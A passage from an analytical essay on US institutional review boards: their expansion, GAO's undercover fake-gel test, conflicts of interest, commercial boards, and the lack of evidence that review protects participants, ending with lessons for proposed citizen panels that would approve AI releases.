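There is also evidence that boards can face pressure to be less cautious. By the mid-2000s, cautious review had become such an obstacle to medical research that offices reorganised to speed it up. They would have had little reason to do this if boards were blamed only for approving too much. Schrag observes that medical researchers, with lives and billions of dollars at stake, can contest decisions or work around the system, perhaps too easily, while historians can't. Asymmetric blame probably most affects applicants with little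 money or influence. AI developers have plenty of both, so a citizen panel might well face stronger pressure to approve a model than most boards have faced to approve an oral history project.

The boards' growth also did little for some people at greater risk. In an essay that the Illinois News Bureau summarised, Gunsalus pointed out that doctors testing new surgical devices and biotechnology companies running genetic tests could escape regulation altogether. Boards expanded mainly inside institutions they already covered, where requiring another form was easy.

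### What the boards can say for themselves

Social research sometimes hurts people. A 1976 survey for the National Commission covered 2,039 projects, and three reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed someone. Four of the 729 behavioural projects, or about one in 180, reported harmful effects. These numbers are probably too low, since a researcher may never hear that a subject's employer saw the file. They also don't measure how severe the harm was. One senior health official warned in 1979 that an identifiable record of someone's childhood mental illness could follow that person for life.

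However, neither he nor his colleagues at NIH gave an example of a study that had done this. McCarthy argued that documented abuses were rare because the policy was working. Schrag objects that this confuses correlation with cause. The argument is also convenient, because a large number of abuses would have justified review too. The period after 1981 offers a rough test, because many social studies were exempt and federal rules left universities free not to review others. Bledsoe and colleagues know of no reports that harm from social research increased over time. This is only weak evidence against McCarthy's argument, because nobody was systematically looking for harm.

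Some critics of the boards accepted part of the case for them. Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's board and campaigned alongside Pool, thought review was appropriate for research on people who couldn't protect themselves. For research on legally competent people, he proposed requiring prior review only if it involved deceit, intrusion on the person or the withholding of resources that they needed or were used to. Under this rule, the MIT interviews would not have needed review, but the migraine trial would have. The rule is also much easier to apply than the list of exemptions that officials adopted.

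Boards can also fairly say that they didn't choose most of the expansion. Federal officials wrote the broad definitions, narrowed the exemptions and told universities not to let researchers exempt themselves. McCarthy's office distributed model agreements that encouraged universities to apply federal standards to research without federal funding, and by 1985 Pattullo estimated that most had signed. The trade article *Mission creep* quotes a participant in the Illinois project who described universities as "running scared". Bledsoe and colleagues, though critical, found no evidence that any board had systematically tried to suppress research.

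Investigators also make understandable mistakes about the rules, which are complicated. Babb remembers feeling anxious as a new board member when she first saw the eight standard elements of consent and the different waivers, each with its own conditions. She could ask the staff for help, but a researcher who submits one study every few years might not realise they need to ask.

Researchers in new fields are especially likely not to know that the rules apply to them. *IRBs and Security Research* (Garfinkel, 2008) describes computer security specialists who had begun to study human error and were only then learning that federal rules covered them. Garfinkel warned that a strict reading of those rules could stifle their work. But a researcher who sends office workers a fake request for their passwords to see who complies is deceiving them, and even Pattullo would have wanted somebody to look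 at the plan first.

### Shrinking the remit by rule

The Illinois group had recommended removing some fields, such as journalism and oral history, from review. Five years later Gunsalus said solutions remained elusive, according to the trade article *Combating 'mission creep' in IRB review*. The government eventually did much of what the group had asked. It issued a revised Common Rule in 2017, which most institutions had to follow from January 2019. Under the revised rule, oral history, journalism and similar work about specific individuals do not count as research. The rule also widened the exemptions for interviews and added one for harmless behavioural experiments on adults, such as asking volunteers to solve puzzles under different levels of noise.

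The revision also ended annual review for most studies that qualify for the expedited route, and for riskier studies that only have data left to analyse. A board that wants to keep reviewing such a study every year must record why. This is a sensible answer to asymmetric blame, because it makes the board justify the extra caution.

It isn't clear how much work this saved. Boards should have fewer annual renewals to process, but no national count shows whether their total workload fell. Exempt studies still take up staff time, and researchers still have to apply for confirmation. After the new rule took effect, the typical exempt study waited a week or more for that confirmation, according to review times that AAHRPP and several universities reported for 2021 and later. This was usually quicker than expedited review.

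The revised rule left the main cause of this in place, since federal guidance still favours having someone other than the investigator confirm an exemption. Institutions can still review more than the rule requires, and they still have to satisfy auditors. Babb concluded that the revision did not fundamentally change a system in which the government leaves private offices to work out what compliance means. She wrote too early to measure the effects, but later figures on exempt studies are consistent with her view.

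The federal change under discussion in 2026, a single board for multisite trials that the FDA regulates, would cut duplicate reviews without removing any type of study from the boards' remit. Schrag reports a more thorough approach considered in Finland, where the national advisory board on research ethics concluded that a social science project should need review only if it has one of six listed features, such as physical intervention or exposure to exceptionally strong stimuli. Under that approach, a researcher can begin without review unless her study has a listed feature, and she gets the benefit of the doubt. The American rule covers nearly everything and then exempts some of it, so a nervous institution will usually review a study when in doubt.

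## Do boards defer to the investigators they review?

Boards ask for far more paperwork than they did in the early 1990s, but they can require a form without checking what the investigator writes on it. Critics of mission creep think boards interfere too much, and other critics think boards are too trusting. Both could be right about the same board, which might send back a consent form three times and never find out whether the drug's maker told the truth about its animal studies.

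"Deference" can mean at least three things. The board for the migraine trial might trust the facts in the application, such as the investigator's medical licence or the results of earlier tests. It might accept her scientific judgement that monthly blood tests are frequent enough to catch liver damage. Or it might go easy on her because she is a colleague or, at a commercial board, because her sponsor is paying for the review. The board could catch a false statement by checking records, but to correct an honest misjudgement it would need a member who knows enough to disagree. Favouritism depends on who sits on the board and who pays for it.

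### GAO's undercover test

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO tested whether boards check what applicants tell them. Kutz told Congress that his team invented a gel for women recovering from surgery and a medical device company whose address was a mailbox. According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the plan was to pour a litre of the gel into a patient's abdomen, supposedly to help her heal. Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, said the protocol was based on a real study of a product that the FDA had withdrawn after deaths and infections.

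The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of a "significant risk" device. The team forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher, and claimed the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale because it was equivalent to an existing product. They searched online for independent boards and chose three that seemed to require less initial paperwork. They sent everything by email or fax so that nobody on the team had to answer a doctor's questions over the phone.

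Coast IRB, a Colorado company, asked for only minor edits, including making the consent form readable for someone with a fifth-grade education. Its board then approved the study by seven votes to none. In the minutes, the board called the gel "probably very safe" and accepted the supposed FDA clearance as evidence that it didn't need to assess the risk further. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. Coast also never asked to see the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

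The other two boards did ask for evidence. One asked for the results of the animal studies, which didn't exist, and its manager later said she had worried that the gel could cause infection or even sepsis. The other asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record his incisions, and asked several questions about when and where the procedures would happen. One of its members told GAO that the board had voted unanimously to reject the protocol, which he called the riskiest he had seen there. Kutz's team lacked the expertise to answer either board and withdrew both applications.

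Coast's approval shows that a board can authorise a dangerous study because of a claim it could have disproved in minutes. The other two boards stopped the study by asking for the evidence behind it, but they didn't detect the fraud either. None of the three questioned the CV or the licence, although the licence was dated 1990 and, as one member of Congress pointed out, Virginia requires doctors to renew theirs every two years. A board can therefore protect patients from a dishonest applicant without realising that he is dishonest, as long as it asks for evidence that is hard to fake.

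GAO tested three boards, all commercial, and picked them for their light paperwork, so the result doesn't mean that a third of all boards would approve a study like this. In Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009), Erica Heath, who ran another independent board, said that GAO had tested the "low-hanging fruit of the industry" and that, even so, two of the three boards didn't approve the study.

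### How seven members approved the gel

Stupak's account of Coast's review suggests that board members deferred mostly to one another. The doctor with primary responsibility for the study told the others that the protocol looked fine. A doctor who reviewed it asked whether the FDA had really approved the substance, but nobody contacted the FDA, and he emailed the other members that a lack of approval wouldn't change his recommendation. The chair told the committee's staff that she had relied on this recommendation and voted without reading the full protocol.

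This unanimous vote of seven people may have reflected little more than one doctor's judgement. University boards face the same risk, since they also rely on a primary reviewer to present each study. Non-scientists often hesitate to challenge scientists, and they are probably the least likely to notice when that reviewer has missed something.

Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, told the committee that the board had done what FDA regulations required, and that the regulations did not require checking a doctor's credentials. He said that Coast had never encountered a fraud like this, and that its medical reviewer knew of a similar product that surgeons used in similar volumes. This suggested the gel might be safe, but the reviewer couldn't know what was in it. When the committee asked Coast for documents months later, a team at Coast took only three or four hours to find that the company,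 phone numbers and licence were false.

Others in the industry disagreed about how much Coast's failure revealed about boards in general. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* quotes Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, who ran the independent board Chesapeake. He thought it unrealistic to expect a board to uncover such an elaborate scheme, and said the test had found "one bad apple". Marjorie Speers, then head of the accrediting association AAHRPP, thought some hospital and university boards could have made the same mistake. She said the protocol had no plan for monitoring patients' safety, and that many boards were unsure what such a plan should contain.

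Checking credentials can matter, though Khin-Maung-Gyi is right that boards aren't detectives. Kutz described a real trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas, in which a 47-year-old man died in 2002 after 22 days of fever, kidney failure and other symptoms. The lead researcher had repeatedly left a man who was not licensed to practise medicine in the United States in charge of the trial. The board also failed to make sure participants learned of serious side effects listed on the drug's warning label.

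### Relying on someone else's check

GAO also set up a fake review board, whose president, according to Stupak, was a three-legged dog named Trooper. HHS registered the board through an online form. It also accepted an "assurance" from the fake device company. An assurance is an institution's declaration that it will follow the rules on human research, and the institution must file one before it can receive federal research money. The company named the fake board as its reviewer and posted the assurance number on the company website.

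A representative of one of the boards that rejected the gel said the number had given the company credibility, because it meant that HHS had recognised the company. But HHS officials told GAO that they didn't check whether the information in these applications was true. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. The officials didn't regard an assurance as meaningful protection against manipulation. According to GAO's 2023 report, HHS later added a disclaimer to its website saying that neither registration nor an assurance meant HHS had evaluated a board's competence.

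Coast made a similar mistake when it relied on FDA clearance instead of assessing the risk itself. A board can often sensibly rely on another body's check, as long as it knows that the check took place and what it covered. The FDA knows more about devices than any board does, and repeating all the agency's work would add months of delay.

### Does a low refusal rate show deference?

Coast reviewed 356 studies over five years and refused at most one, according to figures presented at the hearing. It is hard to say how unusual that was, because the protocol counts that American boards must give the federal registry don't separate approvals from refusals. In the Veterans Affairs study described earlier, only one of 43 boards refused, but the research they reviewed was far less risky than a study using a litre of unknown gel.

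Boards ask for changes much more often than they refuse. The hospital committee in Mozambique asked for more information or a correction on over 90 percent of protocols. A board has little reason to refuse a study if it can get the investigator to fix the problems. If the migraine board thinks monthly blood tests are too infrequent, it can require tests every two weeks and then approve the trial. Its records will show an approval even though it overruled the investigator on an important point.

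Investigators also learn what their board objects to. Someone who saw a colleague's trial held up for having too few blood tests will add more to her own protocol before submitting it. A strict board whose investigators know its views might therefore refuse almost nothing. Other applicants give up before a vote. Two boards stopped GAO's gel, but only one is known to have voted against it, so a count of refusals could easily miss the other.

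The number of changes a board requires isn't a good measure of its independence either. Coast required changes that made the consent form easier to read, even though nobody on its board had properly examined the gel. To find out whether a board defers, someone has to know a protocol's flaws and check whether the board noticed them. Goldman and Katz did this in 1982 with their three flawed protocols, and GAO did it with the gel.

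Some evidence suggests that university boards don't simply defer to investigators' scientific judgement. GAO's 2023 report mentions articles suggesting that university boards take longer than independent ones partly because they try to improve a study's design, instead of asking only whether the study as written would harm anyone. In the recordings of board meetings described earlier, members also paid a lot of attention to the quality of the research, which investigators often resent.

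### Members with ties to industry

The Common Rule's ban on reviewing a study in which a member has a conflicting interest works only if members declare their interests. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at academic institutions and published the results in 2015. GAO's 2023 report summarises what they found among members who said they had conflicts:

- 20 percent did not always disclose the conflict to the board.
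- 32 percent did not always leave the room while the board considered the study.
- 25 percent had voted on a study in which they had a conflict.

Ten years earlier, 45 percent had not always disclosed such relationships, so disclosure seems to have improved a good deal. The percentages cover only members who reported a conflict, so they don't mean that a quarter of all members voted improperly. But members were describing their own conduct, and some may not have admitted breaking the rule.

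GAO asked eleven boards how they handle such conflicts. Nine require members to disclose potential conflicts when they join, and ten remind members at the start of meetings to step aside where necessary. Only one said it checks the public register of drug and device companies' payments to doctors. The others may be relying on what their members tell them, as Coast relied on what its applicant told it.

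Jonathan Green, who directs NIH's office for protecting research subjects, considers financial ties of this kind a fairly minor problem, because a member who owns shares in a drug company can leave the room. He and Stephen Rosenfeld argued in a 2023 paper in *Nature Medicine* that the larger conflict is built into how boards operate. *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023), a trade article based on an interview with Green, describes their argument.

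Investigators, institutions and sponsors all want quick reviews that require little of them, and all can pressure a board. A university controls its board's budget. Investigators can complain to the university's leaders or take their grants to another institution. Patients in a trial would benefit from a slower, more careful review, but most don't know the board exists, and those who do have no way to hold it to account.

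This argument applies to university boards as much as to commercial ones, and doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. A chair who has heard ten complaints about delay this year and none about lax review will naturally try to speed up review. However, Green and Rosenfeld's theory seems to predict quick, light review, whereas universities spent the late 1990s and early 2000s making review slower and heavier. Fear of federal penalties evidently outweighed investigators' complaints at that time. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether regulators or investigators have more recently given the university reason to fear them.

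Green and Rosenfeld would make boards non-profit, fund them with public money and separate them from research institutions. These changes would remove the pressure from clients and colleagues, although a government that pays for the boards could press them to hurry. Green and Rosenfeld also want a process for judging claims that a board's decision harmed someone in a study.

### The growth of commercial boards

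Independent boards' share of investigational drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, but part of that rise may be temporary. FDA officials told GAO that pandemic restrictions may have reduced the number of trials that university and hospital boards reviewed in 2020, when the independent boards' share was 41 percent, and in 2021. However, the share had been rising long before the pandemic, as companies paid for more trials and regulators encouraged using one board for many sites.

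The number of independent boards fell over the same period, as private equity firms merged many of them. Two of the resulting companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 percent of the drug research that went to independent boards in 2021. That was roughly 44 percent of all drug research in the FDA's data.

WCG began in 2012 as a merger of Western IRB, which had given an unusually large share of its seats to non-scientists, and Copernicus. According to Stupak, Copernicus had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud it had received. Other members of Congress at the hearing linked the drug to liver failure and deaths.

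Most of the eleven experts GAO interviewed were concerned that an emphasis on profit or speed might have made boards with private equity backing less attentive to harm. Three said that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client. Coast's marketing invites this suspicion. It sent out coupons for a free review worth $1,300, encouraging researchers to "coast through your next study".

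These are opinions about incentives, and GAO did not measure whether patients were worse off. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, quotes Warren as saying the GAO report found that private equity creates boards "beholden to their clients" and increases the risk of harm. GAO had attributed the remark about clients to some of its interviewees. FDA inspectors did record serious violations more often at independent boards than at boards generally (7 percent of inspections compared with 4 percent), but many of the violations they cite concern minutes and written procedures.

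Independent boards reply that they keep the business separate from the review. Dueber said Coast's reviewers were contractors who knew nothing about its income. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample bar people who run the business from sitting on the review board. Some also forbid members to own shares in the company or prevent investors from seeing protocols. Defenders also say these boards have the money to pay members and train staff well. Two boards without private equity backing told GAO that the whole field had benefited from the training.

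Independent boards can also point out that a university earns money from the research its own board approves. Four of the five affiliated boards in the sample exclude the people who bring in research funding, which suggests that universities also see a danger that money could influence reviews.

These safeguards should stop a salesman from pressuring a reviewer, but a dissatisfied sponsor can still take its next trial elsewhere, and managers who know this decide how many staff to hire and how fast reviews should be. On the other hand, a commercial board can lose its whole business if it is caught approving something dangerous. Coast announced its closure within weeks of the hearing, while a university whose board made the same mistake would probably have kept its board and replaced the chair. But sponsors can only punish failures they hear about, and Coast's became public because GAO set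 out to find it.

### When is trust reasonable?

No board can verify everything in a protocol. The sociologist Adam Hedgecoe, who observed research ethics committees in Britain, described how members rely on trust, judging the applicant when they can't check a claim. Members of the migraine board may know from earlier trials that the investigator keeps good records and calls promptly when a patient falls ill. They can judge from that experience, more reliably than from any document, whether she will do what she promises this time.

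Trust of this kind is reasonable when members have experience of the applicant, she has a reputation to lose, and they would soon find out if she let them down. It should also extend only to what they have experience of. Her honesty is a good reason to believe she will report a bad liver test, but it is very little evidence of whether the tablet damages livers, since an honest investigator can be wrong about a new drug.

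Coast had none of these grounds for trust, since it had never dealt with the company or met the researcher. The claim about FDA clearance was also important and easy to check, and a board should look up claims like that. It needn't check whether a clinic has a parking space for patients, and it can't check in advance that an investigator will be kind to them. But when one claim is the main reason for thinking a device is safe, and a public database can settle it, a board that relies on trust puts patients at risk to save a few minutes.

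University boards can also trust the wrong people if they don't check credentials. Speers told Relias Media that they generally don't, and that they assume anyone employed by the institution is qualified. The independent boards accredited by her association do check, she said, and some visit research sites, because they often don't know the investigators. She had an interest in praising these boards, but her account fits Hedgecoe's observation, since a board that doesn't know an investigator has more reason to look at documents.

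When reviews move to a single board, knowing the investigators becomes less useful. GAO found that four of the five affiliated boards in its sample, or their institutions, routinely visit research sites on their own premises, even without a complaint. None of these affiliated boards makes routine visits when it reviews studies for other institutions. Two of the six independent boards make routine visits. Two others said they rely on sponsors, which have a financial stake in the trial, to oversee the sites and report violations.

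### Can a sponsor try another board after a refusal?

A company that runs trials in private clinics can choose its board, so it can often take a rejected protocol to another one. A university investigator has less freedom because she normally needs her institution's agreement to use an outside board. Kutz told Congress that after two real boards had rejected the gel, his GAO team could have had its own fake board approve it. When GAO later called one of the two real boards, someone there asked whether anybody else had approved the protocol and added, "Oh, boy".

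Members of Congress called this practice "IRB shopping", but nobody at the hearing could say how common it was. A sponsor that already knows which boards are quick and undemanding may be able to go to one of them first, without waiting for a refusal elsewhere, and no record will show that it avoided the others. One real company sent GAO's fake board a protocol to add a clinic to a continuing trial that involved invasive surgery. Its research coordinator mentioned the low price and quick turnaround when asked why the company had picked that board.

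Seeking a second opinion is sometimes legitimate. Boards often disagree, some refusals are mistakes, and a sponsor with a good study should be able to take it to another board. But repeated attempts also make bad studies more likely to be approved. If each board independently has a one-in-five chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, a sponsor willing to try five boards has about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

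If sponsors had to give the next board the written reasons for a refusal, they could still get a second opinion, but the new board would know which problems to check for. Coast's members might have read the protocol more carefully if they had known that another board had asked for the animal studies and never received them.

A single national panel of citizens would prevent an AI developer from shopping among panels within the country. But if organisers drew a new panel for each application, a developer could make small changes to a refused model and resubmit it, which would amount to trying another board. The new panel would need to see the earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

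## Is there evidence that review protects people?

GAO's test with a fake gel showed that a board can approve something dangerous, but not whether boards usually make real patients safer. In 2023 GAO found that neither of the agencies that oversee the boards, the FDA and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), had assessed how well review protects people. Official bodies had been recommending work on this since 1998.

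GAO attributed the gap to the lack of a validated measure of protection, uncertainty about how review contributes to safety, and limited money for finding out. While revising the Common Rule, agencies considered a national database of adverse events (medical problems that arise during a study, whether or not the study caused them). OHRP officials thought it could help compare boards, but many commenters doubted that the data would mean much, and the agencies dropped the idea. The doubts were reasonable, since a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews sleep questionnaires, however well each does its job.

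### What federal inspectors look for

OHRP aims for three to four routine inspections a year. More than 1,600 organisations run boards under its oversight, so at four a year it would need about 400 years to visit them all. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, which each year covered roughly 13 percent of the organisations it oversees.

OHRP's inspections are more thorough than the FDA's. An OHRP team of eight to ten people examines the records of 30 to 50 studies and watches one or two board meetings, while FDA inspectors sample up to three protocols. The closer look probably does find more violations, but the two agencies' rates aren't comparable. OHRP found that the board had broken a rule in 52 percent of its routine inspections, but that figure includes lesser violations and comes from only 29 inspections. The FDA's figure of 4 percent counts only serious violations.

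Neither percentage measures whether patients were safer. The federal advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP (2023), observed that inspectors mostly cite procedural faults and seldom find that a study's risks were unreasonable relative to its benefits. A board that follows procedure could therefore pass an inspection even after approving a study it should have refused.

Boards' own assessments have a similar weakness. Nine of the eleven boards in GAO's sample collected performance data, but mostly on workload, speed, customer satisfaction and compliance. Only one surveyed research participants. *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* (Fernandez Lynch, Abdirisak and colleagues, 2020) examined ten tools for measuring the quality of boards, and eight had no way to assess what happened to participants.

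### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose the migraine board requires researchers to stop treatment if a patient's liver tests worsen, and nobody's liver fails. The requirement may have saved someone, or the tablet may have been harmless. If a patient dies, the board may still have reviewed the trial well, because review can reduce risk without eliminating it.

*On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (OHRP and FDA, 2024) summarises a federal webinar at which Luke Gelinas, a senior board chair at the commercial company Advarra, argued that judging boards by injuries would condemn some careful boards and clear some careless ones. He would ask instead whether a board was justified in approving a study, given what it knew at the time. That is a fair way to judge a single decision, but boards could make justified decisions every time and still prevent very little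 harm.

Other safeguards also make the boards' effect hard to isolate. In a trial of an experimental drug, the manufacturer, the hospital and the investigator all have reasons to avoid injuring patients, and the FDA examines the trial plan. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, since federal rules require review of most risky research. The exceptions, such as privately funded work on new surgical techniques, differ from drug trials in too many other ways.

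Most research on the boards doesn't measure whether they protect people. Resnik (2015) argued in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* that further studies of boards' membership, staffing, speed or consistency won't show whether review works unless they also collect data on subjects' welfare and rights. He is right, because two boards that agree on every protocol may be missing the same danger, and a board that halves its review time may have become more efficient or less careful.

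Resnik suggested testing review with randomised trials or with studies that follow participants over time. A trial that looked for serious injuries would have to be very large. If one participant in 1,000 suffered a serious, preventable injury without review, and review halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 participants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because people in the same study face the same risks. By comparison, the trials behind the 50 new therapies that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2021 had a little over 38,000 participants in total.

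Researchers would also find it hard to justify exempting risky studies from review at random. A more realistic trial would compare two kinds of review and measure an outcome more common than injury, such as whether participants can name the main risks of the study they joined. A citizen panel would review far fewer AI models than boards review studies, so its effect would be even harder to separate from chance.

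The University of Pennsylvania, describing a consortium that studies the boards, says their burdens are well studied but their benefits are not, partly because harm that happened is easier to document than harm that review prevented. This is another reason the published evidence probably makes boards look worse than they are.

### Which criteria boards discuss

The most direct evidence of whether boards apply the federal criteria comes from another study by Lidz and colleagues, published in 2012. They recorded 20 meetings at ten academic medical centres and examined the 104 applications that the boards discussed. For each criterion, they checked whether the application dealt with it adequately or the board talked about it. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* gives these results:

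| Criterion | Application was adequate | Board discussed it in the remaining cases | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimising risk | 22 of 104 | 65 of 82 | 17 |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 13 of 104 | 39 of 91 | 52 |
| Selecting subjects fairly | About half | About 40 percent | About 31 |

The first row is encouraging. When an application said too little about limiting risk, the board usually noticed, and it left the matter unresolved in only two of the 65 cases it discussed. Without a board, some of those studies would presumably have gone ahead with the gap. The recordings can't show whether the discussions made anyone safer, but resolving these gaps could have.

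The second row is worse. In half the cases, neither the application nor the board adequately compared the study's risks with its benefits, which is central to deciding whether a study should happen. Lidz told Relias Media that boards often take the benefit for granted and find it hard to judge whether a study will teach anyone anything. The boards' guidance may not help much. *Flying Blind*, a study of the materials that boards give to applicants and members, found that these materials often leave out technical matters such as bias and confounders (other factors that could explain a result). The study searched only for mentions of these topics, so it may overstate how much useful guidance there is.

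*Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that board members may say little because a proposal is straightforward or because they settled a question while reading the protocol at home. But these reasons can't excuse all the gaps. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which discusses the same recordings, reports that 21 percent of the reviews of studies above minimal risk didn't address ways to reduce the risk.

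Lidz thought the discussions were thoughtful and serious, and suggested that chairs keep a checklist. A checklist would be easy to introduce and would probably prevent some omissions. But members might also say one sentence about each item and move on, so it is worth testing before every board adopts it.

Consent got by far the most attention. Boards discussed it in 98 percent of reviews, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections* reports that they asked for changes to the consent document in 88 percent of those cases. These requests don't show that patients were better informed as a result. Most of the forms that boards approved for the ventilator trial still lacked a required element, though they might have been worse before review. Researchers could test whether review makes forms easier to understand by giving volunteers either the submitted or the approved version and comparing how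 much each group understood.

### A failure in an approved trial

One of the clearest documented failures concerns consent. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial called SUPPORT tested which oxygen level would best prevent an eye disorder that can cause blindness in premature babies. Investigators at 22 American sites randomly assigned babies to a lower or a higher range of oxygen, both within the accepted guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower group developed the disorder, but significantly more died.

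OHRP investigated the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, and found in 2013 that the consent forms approved by the university's board had not described all the reasonably foreseeable risks. The forms left out the possibly higher risk of eye disease in one group and the higher risk of death in the other. Parents would have wanted to know about these risks most, and the board missed the omissions even though boards discuss consent more than any other subject.

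It is less clear that the board failed to protect the babies' health. A baby outside the trial might have received either level of oxygen in ordinary care, and refusing the trial would have left doctors unaware that the lower level was more dangerous. After the trial, the American Academy of Pediatrics changed its guidelines to favour higher levels. The board could have approved the same trial with an honest consent form. Some parents might have declined, but this would have respected the parents and still produced the result.

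OHRP suspended its enforcement action until it could explain what counts as a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. It published draft guidance in 2014 and was still finalising it in January 2023. If the regulator took that long to settle what boards should have disclosed, anyone else will find it difficult to score boards on whether they disclosed it.

SUPPORT and the Texas antipsychotic trial, in which a patient died, show that approval doesn't guarantee that participants are adequately informed or that a study is run safely. How often approved studies go wrong can't be estimated from these cases, because such cases become known only when someone investigates.

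### How strong is the case for the boards?

The best argument for the boards is that some abuses in research before 1974 would be very hard to get approved today. Even a deferential board would be unlikely to let an investigator leave men with syphilis untreated when penicillin was standard care, because the investigator would have to persuade it that the risks were reasonable and that the men had agreed to them.

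SACHRP wrote that, anecdotally, such abuses seem to have ended or at least become less common. But the committee was uncertain how much the boards had contributed, since investigators are also better educated in research ethics and medicine has become more open. The Tuskegee study is a poor test of how review worked for grant holders. It continued for six years after prior review became a condition of federal research grants, but the Public Health Service ran the study itself.

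Boards may also deter bad proposals. An investigator who expects a board to read her protocol might abandon an abusive plan before writing it down, leaving no record that the board had prevented anything. The recordings suggest that deterrence has limits, because 82 of the 104 applications included too little about minimising risk even though the investigators knew a board would read them. But leaving out an explanation is a much smaller fault than planning to deceive or endanger patients. Deterrence is most plausible for flagrant abuses, since investigators can be fairly sure a board would refuse them.

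Nobody has measured deterrence of this kind. Researchers could partly test for it by comparing how certain kinds of studies were designed before and after the revised Common Rule exempted them. Those studies pose little risk, though, so the comparison would provide little evidence about drug trials.

The third argument, and the one with the least evidence, is that review helps the public trust research. Holly Taylor, a bioethicist at NIH who moderated the 2024 webinar, called public trust the "Holy Grail" of the boards' work, but the field has no agreed way to measure how much the boards contribute to it. SACHRP notes that participants often know little about the boards. If review does increase trust, it may do so mostly by preventing scandals or by reassuring the doctors who invite patients to join.

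The boards probably prevent some flagrant abuse, and the recordings show them asking useful questions about ordinary risks. Nobody knows how many injuries those questions prevent. This lack of evidence isn't a good reason to abolish the boards, because it also leaves us unable to tell how many people would be hurt without them.

### What happened after GAO's recommendation

GAO recommended that OHRP and the FDA bring together people with relevant experience to examine ways of measuring the boards' effectiveness, and adopt suitable ones. In October 2023, SACHRP proposed more money in the short term for existing inspections, training and peer review, while admitting that these measure effectiveness only indirectly. For the longer term, it proposed research grants to develop better measures. It also warned that boards might work towards whatever the government chose to measure, as schools teach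 to a test.

The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight, which Taylor helps lead, had been working on measures of effectiveness since 2018. At the October 2024 webinar, speakers discussed four options: checking studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' deliberations. Taylor said the field did not yet know how to measure any component of effectiveness well.

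In a 2021 survey by the accrediting association AAHRPP, 73 percent of respondents thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. But only 103 of the 253 administrators surveyed replied, and all of them worked for organisations that had chosen to become accredited. They may be right, but the survey collected only their opinions and no data on participants.

GAO has since marked this recommendation as implemented because the agencies held the discussions it asked for. But HHS adopted no new way of measuring effectiveness, so the question GAO raised in 2023 remains unanswered.

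Federal oversight then shrank. HHS terminated SACHRP effective 31 March 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee*. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reported that HHS dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, in July after six months in the post. Klote had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, put OHRP's remaining staff at about ten, compared with about 40 at full strength. GAO had counted about 21 before the cuts, so the office seems to have lost roughly half its staff.

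Most members of NACHRP, a new independent committee, come from SACHRP. Its first project concerns a simpler review process for low-risk studies outside the federal rules, according to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026). Klote told the publication that boards waste effort on "imaginary fires", such as formatting errors in harmless consent forms, and should instead monitor high-risk studies after approval. That seems sensible, since a board that reads only the plan can't see whether the investigator follows it. But the committee has no federal authority, and its first project deals more with the burden of review than with how well review works.

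OHRP is still operating, and its *April/May Newsletter* (2026) covers training and reports of incidents in studies. In December 2025, HHS told GAO that OHRP was building a system that would use complaints, incidents and funding data to help it choose which institutions to inspect, but that staff cuts would slow the work. The FDA estimated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it can manage. It plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, because they review about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection.

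These plans should send inspectors to the boards that affect the most people, but inspectors will still mainly check compliance. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, an advocacy brief, proposes that Congress direct HHS to include patient protection in its standard of effectiveness. HHS would then have to solve the measurement problem it has so far only discussed.

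## What would citizen approval of each AI release involve?

Researchers could in principle measure what review boards achieve, because the boards have a fixed legal form, but citizen approval of AI releases has no agreed design. None of the proposals described below would have citizens vote on each release. One would let citizens choose rules for AI models in general, while the others would have experts, officials or private auditors review particular models or projects.

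### What the nearest proposals would have people decide

Citizens would have the largest role under the plan in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), which proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 people, selected at random from across the United States for two-year terms. A model's constitution sets out the values and rules its developer wants it to follow. After a three-month briefing on AI, the Council would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by developers, research organisations and members of the public. Each public submission would need 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, would check the submissions and test how models trained on each constitution behaved. Developers could ignore the Council's choices, but they would lose access to federal contracts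 that required one of the three.

Frazier prefers a random sample to a general vote partly because of Facebook's experience. The company once let users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because turnout was low.

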